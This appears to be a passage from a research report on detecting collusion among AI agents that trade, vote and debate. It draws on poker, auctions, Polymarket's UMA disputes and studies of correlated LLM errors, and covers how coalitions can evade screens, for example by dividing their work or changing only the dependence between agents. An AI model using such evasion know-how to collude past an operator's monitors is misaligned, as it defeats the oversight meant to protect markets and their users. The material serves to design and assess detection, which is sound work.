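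Any correction for multiple testing reduces the power to detect a real cartel. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) reports independence tests for pairs of firms while a cartel was active. At least 16 pairs had p-values below 0.05, but only two did after correction. One pair had a correlation of −0.76 over 14 auctions, and the correction raised its p-value from 0.0015 to 0.051.

How much evidence to require before flagging an agent depends on what happens to flagged agents. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, study an auction that sells to apparently honest bidders first and offers suspected colluders only what is left. They found that missing a colluder does less damage than wrongly flagging an honest bidder. An operator that automatically excludes flagged agents probably has a similar reason to require strong evidence. If flags only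 determine whose logs a person reads, more false alarms are acceptable.

### Combining weak evidence

Combining the nine correlations into one result per pair reduces the number of tests to 45. Several weak signs of collusion can also add up to strong evidence when combined, but only if the analyst accounts for how closely the correlations are related to each other.

Suppose that A1 and A2's trades, votes and debate sides each give a result of z = 1.5, meaning a correlation 1.5 standard errors above zero. Each has a one-sided p-value of 0.067, so none is significant. Stouffer's method adds the z-values and divides by the standard deviation of their sum:

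Z = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) ÷ √(3 + 6ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the results when agents are honest. If the results are independent, ρ is zero and Z is 4.5 ÷ √3 = 2.60, with a p-value of 0.005. If ρ is 0.5, Z is only 4.5 ÷ √6 = 1.84 and the p-value is 0.033. Neither is enough when testing 45 pairs, which requires a Z of about 3.1. The analyst can estimate ρ from the shuffled data, provided each agent's three actions stayed together.

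Fisher's method combines p-values instead. It calculates −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃), which follows a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom if the agents are honest and the results are independent. Three p-values of 0.067 give 16.2 and a combined p-value of 0.013, which is weaker evidence than Stouffer's 0.005. Fisher's method does better when the evidence comes mostly from one mechanism. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.5, it gives 0.002, while Stouffer's gives 0.016.

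For the same reason, adding up all nine correlations would nearly hide the coalition that divided its work. Its one informative correlation has a z of about 3.2. The other eight add only noise, so the sum divided by its standard deviation of 6 is about 0.5.

Correlations with opposite signs can also cancel when combined. If A1 and A2 both trade on the truth and vote against it, their trades are positively correlated, and so are their votes, but each agent's trades are negatively correlated with the other's votes. The analyst therefore has to specify in advance which pattern to look for, or test for each separately and correct for the extra tests.

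E-values are more flexible when the relationship between results is unknown. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the agents are honest, like the payoff from a fair $1 bet against their honesty. Honest agents have at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more. One formula is

e = exp(λz − λ² ÷ 2),

where the analyst must choose λ before seeing the data. With λ = 1.5, each z of 1.5 gives an e-value of 3.1. If the three results are independent, the analyst can multiply them to get 29. Otherwise, the analyst can average them, which is valid however closely they are related but leaves only 3.1.

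The operator can also update e-values as new questions arrive. It could average the three mechanisms' e-values within each batch of questions, then multiply the averages across batches. This is valid if each new average has an expected value of at most 1 for honest agents, given all earlier batches. The operator may then stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value would produce extra false alarms. With 45 pairs, the Bonferroni correction raises the required e-value from 20 to 900.

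Simulations of peer review provide some evidence that combining tests helps. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), individual tests generally needed about 50 colluders for near-certain detection, while a combination of three tests needed only about 20. A coalition of three among ten agents gives an analyst far less evidence.

### Measuring who helps whom

Two methods from games don't need a model of how honest agents set prices. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measures how much each player's actions help or hurt every other player. It uses a value function, which estimates a player's expected winnings from any point in the game. If A raises the bet and B's expected winnings go up by 2, A has helped B by 2. Adding up these changes over a game gives a collusion table.

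In their example, A's actions reduced A's points by 3 and C's by 5, but increased B's by 8. B's actions increased A's points by 13, but reduced B's by 6 and C's by 7. The total impact score adds up the effects A and B had on themselves and each other: −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score adds up how much better each of them treated its partner than it treated C: (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33.

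Mazrooei and colleagues tested the scores on a shortened version of three-player Texas Hold'em poker. They used 14 computer players, seven strong and seven weak, and every possible trio played a million hands. One strong pair and one weak pair colluded, and each member valued its partner's winnings at 90% of its own. Four other players were accidental colluders, which always played as if they were cooperating with the player on one side of them.

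The table shows how the two real pairs ranked among all 91. The value functions came from two different poker strategies.

| Value function | Hands per trio | Total impact: strong pair, weak pair | Marginal impact: strong pair, weak pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong player's strategy | 1,000,000 | 1st, 2nd | 2nd, 3rd |
| A medium-quality strategy | 1,000,000 | 1st, 4th | 2nd, 3rd |
| A medium-quality strategy | 100,000 | 1st, 4th | 1st, 3rd |

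The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them. But the scores didn't reliably separate them from the accidental colluders. In their best ranking, the weak pair scored 38.6 and an accidental pair 37.5, each with a margin of error of about 15. Mazrooei and colleagues describe the method as a screen for deciding whom to investigate, not a significance test. Even the smaller run used 100,000 hands per trio, far more than the 200 questions in the example.

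The method would fit a scoring-rule market fairly well because a bad trade leaves a profit for the next trader. In the earlier example under the quadratic rule, A1's false trade to 0.70 gave the trader who corrected it an expected profit of 0.16. An honest trade would have left nothing to correct, so the collusion table would list 0.16 as A1's help to that trader.

Honest mistakes have the same effect, but with a random trading order they should help all agents about equally. A high marginal impact score would show that A1's mistakes helped A2 and A3 more than the others. The analyst would need a good probability estimate for each event, from a source the coalition hadn't influenced. The analyst could use the real outcome instead, but it is noisy.

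Unpaid votes don't affect anyone's earnings, so the analyst would have to guess what each agent wanted from the decision. Even then, a yes vote helps every agent that wants the proposal to pass, whether or not they are colluding.

In the debate, the value function would be the judge's probability of choosing each side. If the judge is an AI model, the operator could estimate this probability through reruns. But a good argument, like a vote, helps everyone on the same side, so the debate would identify partners poorly unless the sides changed often.

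### Measuring dependence without a payoff

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look only at the actions themselves. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of actions x and y. In Rock Paper Scissors, two players who choose randomly and independently have a mutual information of zero. If one always copies the other's random choice, it is ln 3, or about 1.10. It is also 1.10 if one always plays the move that beats the other's, a pattern that an ordinary correlation could miss because the three moves have no natural order.

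Bonjour and colleagues found that the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, where players move simultaneously. They also report that it worked in poker, where players take turns and have hidden cards. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives some theoretical support for looking at dependence, by showing that learning algorithms in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma don't arrive at collusion if their actions are entirely uncorrelated. But a coalition that divides its work could still cast unrelated votes.

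In a market with a vote and a debate, the analyst would first have to account for public information. Suppose the closing price points to yes on half the questions and to no on the rest, and each honest agent independently follows it 90% of the time. The votes of two honest agents then have a mutual information of 0.22 nats because both follow the price. Conditional mutual information removes this effect by measuring dependence separately for questions where the price points to yes and those where it points to no, then averaging the results. For these two agents, it is zero. The analyst could instead group the questions into narrower price ranges, but each range would contain fewer questions.

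Mutual information could cover all three mechanisms at once if the analyst treats an agent's trade, vote and debate side as one combined action. If trades are counted only as up or down, there are eight possible combinations. However, the estimate is biased upward in small samples. With 200 questions and all eight combinations reasonably common for each agent, two independent agents would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.12. The analyst would again need a shuffled baseline that keeps each agent's three actions together.

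An analyst also can't tell from a high value who benefits. Two agents who always take opposite sides can have the same mutual information as two who always agree, so the analyst would have to look at the trades, votes and arguments to see whether the pair was cooperating.

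## What has been found where the same people trade and vote?

Few places keep records of the same people trading and voting on the same questions. Researchers created such records at a university in 2010, and the betting platform Polymarket now produces them every day. In both, the votes decide what the market pays, so an analyst has to look for suspicious agreement between trades and votes, not contradictions.

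### Students who bet on their own ratings

In the fall of 2010, students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute could bet on how their classmates would rate their instructors. *Instructor Rating Markets* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2013) describes markets for ten classes over five periods of about two weeks each. Anyone at the institute could trade with virtual money, but only students enrolled in a class could rate its instructor. They rated at the end of each period, and each share in the class then paid the average rating, from 0 to 100.

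Of the 226 people who registered, 198 traded at least once. The number of active traders fell from 117 in the first period to 33 in the last, while at least 70 people gave ratings in every period. The most successful traders qualified for raffles with prizes of up to $150, so students had a modest reason to rate dishonestly. They also had the means to influence payouts, because several classes had only three to five raters and the trading website showed how many ratings had gone into each past payout. In a class with four raters, one student who switched from the best rating to the worst would lower the payout by 25 points.

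The researchers screened for collusion by looking for groups of raters who gave a class the same rating and each made at least 1,000 in virtual currency by trading its shares in that period. In the last three periods, everyone started with 50,000 in currency and 100 shares of each class. In the clearest case, three students sold shares of one class in the fourth period, rated it low and made about 9,000 between them. Their ratings counted for 20% of the payout, which implies the class had 15 raters. If all three switched their ratings from 100 to 0, they lowered the average by 20 points.

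That payout was the lowest the class ever had, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the payouts alone don't reveal manipulation. The group stood out only because the researchers could match ratings with trades. Pairs of raters made smaller amounts in several other markets, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate.

The three students may also have been honest, since students who dislike a course will expect low ratings, sell its shares and rate it low themselves. The researchers describe the behavior as collusive, but they report no messages or admissions that would show an agreement.

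Identical ratings are weak evidence because students had so few to choose from. They could give only 0 or 100 in the first two periods, and 0, 50 or 100 after that. If 80% of a class honestly gives 100 and the rest give 0, two students will agree 68% of the time. In two of the ten classes, every payout was 100, so all the raters agreed. Most of the filtering therefore comes from the profit requirement, which tends to select active traders. The most successful traders made almost twice as many trades as the less successful ones.

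The study doesn't estimate how often the screen would flag honest students, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that five of 15 raters give a low rating and three of the 15 make a large profit. If profits are unrelated to ratings, all three profitable students will be among the low raters 2.2% of the time. The experiment had 50 combinations of class and period, so under these assumptions about one would show this pattern by chance. More would show it if honest students traded on their own opinions.

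The screen would also miss students who rated dishonestly to help a friend outside the class, and groups that tried to manipulate a payout and lost money.

The best evidence that most students rated honestly is the department head's comparison of ratings from the last three periods with the university's official evaluations, for seven of the classes, all in computer science. The correlation was 0.86, which makes widespread manipulation unlikely, although with only seven classes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.98. The comparison is also too coarse to rule out isolated cases. Even if the three flagged students had lowered one payout by 20 points, the class's average over three periods would have changed by only about 7.

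The researchers also found that enrolled students brought new information to the market. When the price was between the last payout and the next one, enrolled students traded toward the next payout 53.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for everyone else. But the same difference would appear if some students chose their ratings to suit their trades, so it doesn't help distinguish knowledge from manipulation.

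Chakraborty and colleagues were surprised to find so little collusion. They suggest that students may not have understood the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving accurate feedback than about winning prizes. The researchers added the neutral rating of 50 at students' request, which supports the second explanation, because a student who only wanted to move the payout would have no use for it.

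### Polymarket's disputed bets

Polymarket has the same basic arrangement, but with real money and much larger stakes. Whoever proposes an outcome posts a bond, typically $750, and a challenger must match it. Some challenges send the question back for a new proposal. Others lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens held, and an answer needs 65% to pass. Token holders argue about the disputes on Discord, a chat platform. The same person may therefore trade, vote and argue about the same question, although no judge decides who won the argument.

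Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), a dataset covering Polymarket up to September 2026, contains 1.9 billion trades and 2.1 million proposed outcomes, but only 4,334 disputes. Most disputes probably have innocent causes. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in the decision "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

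In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that it could link at least 60% of the past year's active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had a financial stake. UMA's rules allow voters to have such a stake.

These counts show that voters often had a motive to vote dishonestly, but not that they acted on it. The more people vote on a dispute, the more likely it is that at least one of them holds the contract. If a dispute has 100 voters and each has only a 0.2% chance of holding the contract, at least one of them will hold it about 18% of the time, which is close to the share the Journal found.

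A conflict of interest matters more if the voter has many tokens. According to the Journal, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, reports that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* gave an earlier figure of about 30% for the top ten, but may have measured concentration differently.

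However, one person can own several wallets, and a single wallet can hold the votes of many people. A startup called UMA.rocks, for instance, lets token holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee. It accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

Concentrated voting power can affect how a bet is settled. In a March 2025 bet, traders exchanged about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues write that no qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed "yes" as the answer. Another user challenged the proposal, but the voters accepted it. A single actor cast 25% of the votes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack, according to a news headline that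 Liu and colleagues cite.

If the 65% threshold applied, voters with at least another 40% must have supported the same answer as the actor with 25%. Some of those voters may have been partners or held the same bet, but others may have misread the rules or expected "yes" to win.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often an attack on the vote could be profitable. For 3,029 disputed markets, they compared the value of all outstanding contracts with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The contracts were worth more in 24 markets. This comparison overstates the possible gain, because an attacker would rarely hold every contract that benefits from a false result. But it also overstates the cost of an attack, because UMA has no independent check that would take tokens away from a dishonest majority.

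### Agreement without collusion

UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. The rule is meant to push voters toward the correct answer, but it can also lead them to agree on a wrong one without communicating.

Suppose a voter gains 1 by voting with the majority and loses 1 otherwise. She is 90% sure that "no" is correct, but she thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. A yes vote earns her 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and a no vote loses her the same amount. Her confidence that "no" is correct doesn't affect either result. If enough other voters also expect "yes" to win, they will vote for it and it will win.

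Rahman and colleagues explain that such systems often work because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on. The systems can fail when voters see that large token holders favor a different answer, and Rahman and colleagues give the minerals bet as an example. So at least some of the other "yes" votes may have come from people who had no bet and no agreement with anyone.

UMA keeps votes secret until the voting ends, which prevents voters from copying one another's ballots. They can still guess the result from the discussion beforehand. One person told DL News that the trick is to push an argument just as people are voting, so that opponents respond too late. Someone could use this tactic to coordinate votes without a private deal.

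Voters may also agree because Polymarket has told them how to read the rules. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in late May 2026 but disclosed the sale on June 1, one day after the deadline of a bet on whether it would sell any. Polymarket stated that nobody had confirmed the sale in time. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that the voters upheld "no". Before the vote ended, one trader argued that voters would have to ratify Polymarket's reading even if they found it ridiculous.

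Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 such clarifications on Polymarket. Most came after the system had opened a request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. The public information in a test therefore has to include the version of the rules that voters saw, not just the original question.

The market price is a poor substitute for that information. In the Strategy dispute, "yes" fell below one cent while the vote was still running, although the sale had happened before the deadline. By then traders were forecasting the vote. If they had expected a coalition to win a dispute dishonestly, the price would have moved in the same way, and a test that controlled for price could mistake the coalition's votes for honest ones.

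A large majority is weak evidence of collusion. In one dispute, voters cast 87% of the tokens for the view that a cease-fire between Israel and Lebanon also covered Hezbollah. Traders who lost money set up a Discord forum to discuss alleged manipulation by large token holders. A coalition could have produced that majority, but so could voters who sincerely read the rules that way or expected others to.

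### Testing whether votes follow positions

The foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. Its spokesman said the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. Polymarket's spokeswoman said only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote.

Some voters argue that having a stake makes them better judges. A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, known as Scout, admitted that he routinely bet on disputes he also took part in voting on. He told the Journal that voters without a stake spend at most five minutes on research, while those with money at risk try to find the best answer. UMA.rocks removed him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies.

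Scout's argument is plausible, and it makes the obvious test hard to interpret, because honest research could also lead people to vote for the outcomes they bet on.

The timing of a bet could help separate the two explanations. Someone who bought "yes" on Strategy in early May was betting that the company would sell bitcoin, and had little reason to think about whether a late disclosure would count. If people holding these early bets still voted "yes" much more often than other voters, prior research into the dispute would be a less convincing explanation.

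An analyst could estimate the difference with the model

probability of a yes vote = αⱼ + γᵢ + β × position,

where position is 1 if the voter held "yes" before the dispute arose, −1 if the voter held "no", and 0 otherwise. The constant αⱼ removes whatever affects all voters in dispute j equally, such as a clarification or the fear of ending up in the minority, and γᵢ removes voter i's general tendency to vote yes. If votes don't follow positions, β should be about zero. A positive β would be evidence of bias, but the bias need not be deliberate, because people may sincerely read ambiguous rules in their own favor.

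Liu and colleagues used voting records and token holdings to study the cost of an attack, but didn't compare individual votes with bets. The Journal's 300 disputes would probably be enough to detect a strong effect. Suppose each dispute had one voter with a stake, half of those voters had bet on the losing side, and an honest voter supports the losing side 10% of the time. About 15 of the 150 voters who bet on the losing side would then vote for it honestly. If bets raised this number to 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But if only one in 20 of the other 135 switched sides to protect a bet, the expected number would be about 22, and a test at the 5% level would miss the effect more than half the time.

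The analyst would also have to know who owns each wallet. The Journal could not identify an account for up to 40% of active voters. Some of them may not trade, while others may use accounts that nobody has linked to them. Counting hidden traders as neutral would make the two groups look more alike and push β toward zero. Market records are also hard to join. Nechepurenko could match only 56% of about 186,000 questions exactly to Polymarket's descriptions of them.

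To find out whether voters with a stake are better informed, an analyst needs a source for the correct answer other than the vote, and language models might provide one. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested five models with web search on 259 disputes that UMA had already settled, telling them to use only information from before the decision. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 cases (90%), and the worst agreed in 71%. The 27 cases where the best model disagreed would be a sensible place to look for false votes. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model may have read the same public arguments that persuaded the voters.

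These findings concern voters who protect their own bets, not coalitions in which some members bet and others vote. DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. Two people named in the report denied messaging token holders. If a token holder with no bet agreed to such a request, β would not detect it at all, and the false vote would make the supposedly neutral voters a worse benchmark. The analyst would have to check whether a token holder sides with the same bettor across many disputes more often than other voters do.

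## How much do honest AI agents agree, and how many false alarms follow?

To tell whether two agents agree suspiciously often, an analyst has to know how often honest agents agree. Honest AI agents can agree very often because many of them share a base model, training data and knowledge of the same facts. This honest dependence, meaning correlation without collusion, varies a lot by task. Between different models, the correlation was close to zero in one auction experiment and about 0.4 in question-answering tests.

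### Why honest agents agree

Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions and marked each answer right or wrong. The errors of two agents with the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For agents with different models, the average was 0.40.

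Part of this similarity comes from preference tuning, a late stage of training that pushes a model toward the answers people like best. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller of two Tulu 3 models and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly affected accuracy, but at 1.5 accuracy dropped by about seven percentage points.

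Using models from different companies only partly reduces agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for the company. Because the models agreed on wrong answers, knowing the right answer can't explain their agreement.

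Models that vote also tend to err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Item difficulty explains only a little of this correlation, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

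A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where N is the number of agents and ρ their average correlation. Kohli's nine judges come to 2.2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 judges that checked e-commerce data, which was worth about 2.6 votes. Errors there had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If the ten agents in the invented example had a correlation of 0.40, they would also be worth only 2.2 votes.

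### When only the dependence changes

Xu and colleagues prove that examining agents one at a time to avoid this problem can fail completely. Suppose collusion changes only how the agents' actions relate to each other, while each agent's own record keeps the distribution it would have if the agent were honest. A single-agent test then flags colluders exactly as often as it flags honest agents. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it catches 5% of colluders, and more data doesn't help.

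A single-agent test uses one record, which has the same distribution whether or not agents collude. Collusion therefore doesn't change the probability of any test result, including a flag.

In the earlier example, two honest agents who each vote against the closing price on 20 of 200 questions do so on about two of the same questions. Two colluders who always did it together would overlap on all 20. Each agent's record contains 20 such votes either way, so only a comparison of the two records shows the difference.

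Xu and colleagues confirmed this in simulated auctions. Over 20,000 rounds, a combination of six single-agent statistics flagged colluders 2% of the time, even when the dependence between the colluders was as strong as possible. A test of pairs of agents detected them every time. Regret audits had a similar weakness, because honest but noisy bidders had at least as much regret as colluders.

Dependence between agents can do damage even if every agent's record looks normal. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, two independent bids spread evenly between 0 and 1 bring the seller 2/3 on average. If the bids are still spread evenly but are always identical, the seller gets only 1/2 on average.

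The theorem's condition is harder to meet in forecasting than in an auction. A forecaster's record includes the outcomes of its questions, so a coalition that pushes false answers would have to stay as accurate and well calibrated as honest agents. If lying makes the coalition less accurate, a single-agent test regains some power, though probably not much if the coalition lies on only a few of 200 questions.

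### Bids from twenty models

Xu and colleagues also measured how similar real language models' bids are. They used twenty models from nineteen developers and gave each model three different prompts, which made sixty agents. Every agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures.

At a temperature of 0.3, under the researchers' strictest model of honest bidding, two agents with the same language model had an average residual correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). For agents with different language models, the average was 0.0001. This suggests that sharing a language model created some dependence in this auction, but the researchers detected none that came merely from both agents being language models.

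The effect of a shared model is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 depending on the developer, and the strictest analysis could rule out zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose, and Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could consider setting a minimum temperature. But Begin and colleagues' results suggest that too high a minimum could make forecasters less accurate.

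The near-zero figure for different models may not apply to the best current ones either. The twenty models included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the frontier, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models' mistakes are more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in trading. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained of the trades was still correlated between models, at roughly 0.5 on average according to the study's variance figures. More capable pairs had higher correlations, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

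Two choices by Ross and colleagues probably raised that number. They removed only the effect of the price gap, so the models' shared reactions to other public information, such as price trends and analysts' views, stayed in the residuals. Xu and colleagues likewise found higher correlations when they controlled for fewer features. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per scenario, which cancels much of each model's randomness. Still, the difference between 0.5 and zero is large, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from capability without testing the same models under both methods.

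### Why forecasting errors look so similar

The highest figures come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar tuning and architectures as causes, but the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

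Xu and colleagues argue that their own result differs because the tasks differ. A forecasting question has a true answer that every competent model approaches, so the models' answers become correlated. An auction has no correct bid, which leaves more room for each model's own strategy.

This is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Two models' errors on the same question therefore both include that outcome, which alone makes the errors correlated. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve yes. Each error then has a variance of 1/12 from the random number plus 1/4 from the outcome, or 1/3 in total. The two errors share the 1/4, so their correlation is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 0.75.

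So a correlation of 0.77 is almost what random guessing would produce. Spiro's models were much better than random guessers, so they must have shared some knowledge, but the correlation doesn't measure how much of their judgment they shared. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the squared errors of six models, four of them newer, on Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025. This figure is hard to interpret for the same reason, because squared errors also depend on the outcome.

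Begin et al. and Kohli avoid this problem because they only count answers as right or wrong. Two random guessers would have a correlation of zero on that measure, so the correlations of about 0.4 in these studies are better evidence that different models share mistakes.

A joint test uses another quantity, the part of a trade, vote or choice of debate side that public information doesn't explain. The market price already reflects some of what the agents know in common, so controlling for it should bring the correlation between honest votes below 0.4. How far below isn't known, so an operator would have to test its own agents to find out.

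### A threshold that more data doesn't lower

Xu and colleagues also looked for honest dependence in a real market, the auctions that decide who assembles new blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Firms called builders assemble the blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. The data cover 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

To limit false alarms to 5% of honest pairs, a screen needs a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. Some builders lawfully bid under several identities, so the researchers first removed pairs they could trace to one operator. Among the remaining pairs, the threshold was 0.81. It fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at almost the same time, which they assumed shared infrastructure. If honest bidders acted independently, a threshold of about 0.026 would have been enough with 20,000 shared auctions, even after correcting for the number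 of pairs.

More data doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues compared results from 100 and 3,000 auctions for 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000. In shuffled data, where pairs correlate only by chance, the correlation that 5% of pairs exceeded fell from 0.15 to 0.03. In the real data, the same threshold fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. More auctions make the estimate of each pair's correlation more precise, but the high correlations remain because the agents in those pairs really do behave similarly.

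The spread of honest correlations matters more for detecting collusion than their average. If every honest pair had a correlation of exactly 0.40, an analyst with enough data could detect a colluding pair at 0.45. But the correlations between Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a pair at 0.45 would not stand out. An operator that knows which model each agent runs on can narrow the range by comparing same-model pairs only with one another.

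The thresholds of 0.50 and 0.81 are rough even for Ethereum. Xu and colleagues knew of no link between the builders in the remaining pairs but had no proof that they were honest, and any undetected collusion would make the thresholds too high. Conversely, 0.50 is too low if some of the builders that bid at the same time were real competitors. The labels covered only builders that had won a block, and the researchers couldn't check them against an independent source. Block builders also don't run language models. As the researchers acknowledge, only an argument connects this half of the study to the experiment with AI agents, so the thresholds shouldn't be applied to forecasters.

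One operator lawfully running several bidders can produce the same pattern as a conspiracy, so Xu and colleagues propose counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify colluders. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, with each bidder's share based on how often it held the leading bid. On one day of data, the index was 0.066 for 40 bidding identities, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping the identities into 23 known operators raised it to 0.228, equivalent to about four. Also grouping identities that bid similarly raised it to 0.278.

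Similar bidding was a fairly good sign that two identities had the same operator. It ranked a same-operator pair above another pair 95% of the time, though the examples came from only six operators and the confidence interval runs from 75% to 99%. Used alone, however, it gave estimates of concentration that varied widely with the settings. An AI forecasting platform is in a better position because it can record the model and owner behind every agent.

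### How many flags are right?

Suppose exactly one of the 45 pairs in the ten-agent example is colluding, and a screen has a power of 90% and a size of 5%. On average it flags 0.9 colluding pairs and 44 × 0.05 = 2.2 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.2) = 29%.

This assumes that the screen flags only 5% of honest pairs. A correlation test with 200 questions achieves that rate when honest agents are independent, by flagging any pair whose correlation is above about 0.14 or below about -0.14. If honest agents are slightly correlated, the test flags far more of them. The table assumes 90% power throughout.

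| True correlation between honest agents | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.053 (same-model bidders in Xu and colleagues' experiment) | 12% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 29% | 7% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 2% |

At 0.20 the screen is useless, because a pair it flags is about as likely to be colluding as a pair picked at random. Raising the threshold would bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but the screen would then miss more collusion.

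The result also depends on how common collusion is, which is rarely known. In *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) assumes that bid rigging affects 2% of public procurement, a figure it considers likely to be conservative. At that rate, with the same power and size, 27% of flagged contracts would be rigged. The CMA also cites a study of seven European countries that found patterns consistent with collusion in about a third of contracts. If a third of contracts were rigged, 90% of flags would be correct. But the study's estimate itself comes from a screen, so it may include many false alarms.

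A second, independent test can make a flag much more reliable. If it has the same power and size as the first, 88% of the pairs that both tests flag are colluding. Repeating the first test on new questions wouldn't achieve this, because two honest agents with the same base model would probably be flagged again for the same reason. The second test needs a different kind of evidence, such as the agents' messages.

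### Uses for an uncertain flag

According to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022), competition authorities mostly use screens to open investigations and choose between cases. The CMA's pilot screening projects with government departments have begun to produce live leads.

Even this modest use fails if there are too many flags. South Korea's competition authority launched an automated screen in 2006, but it gave so many tenders high scores that choosing which to investigate was difficult. The authority finished improving the screen in 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases that it investigated with the screen and sanctioned between 2007 and 2021 date from 2018 or later. In the ten-agent example, an operator could manage to check the roughly three flagged pairs. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

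An operator can also write rules that use flags even when they are uncertain. Kudva and colleagues do this in an auction for identical items that serves suspected colluders last. Every winner pays the same price, which depends only on the bids of the presumed honest group, so the suspected colluders cannot influence it. A wrongly flagged bidder may miss out on an item but never pays more than anyone else.

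The researchers simulated this auction with 110 bidders, ten items and between 10% and 90% of bidders colluding. They measured revenue, the total value buyers got from the items, and the value that went to honest bidders, each relative to an auction without collusion. When bidders' valuations were spread evenly, all three measures stayed at or above 80%, even if a coin flip decided who was flagged. The lowest result was 49% for a standard auction where all winners pay the highest losing bid, and 24% for a sale at a fixed price. With a more skewed distribution of valuations, the new auction's lowest result was 57%, still better than the other two. The advantage here came from the auction's rules, since a coin flip contains no information about who is colluding.

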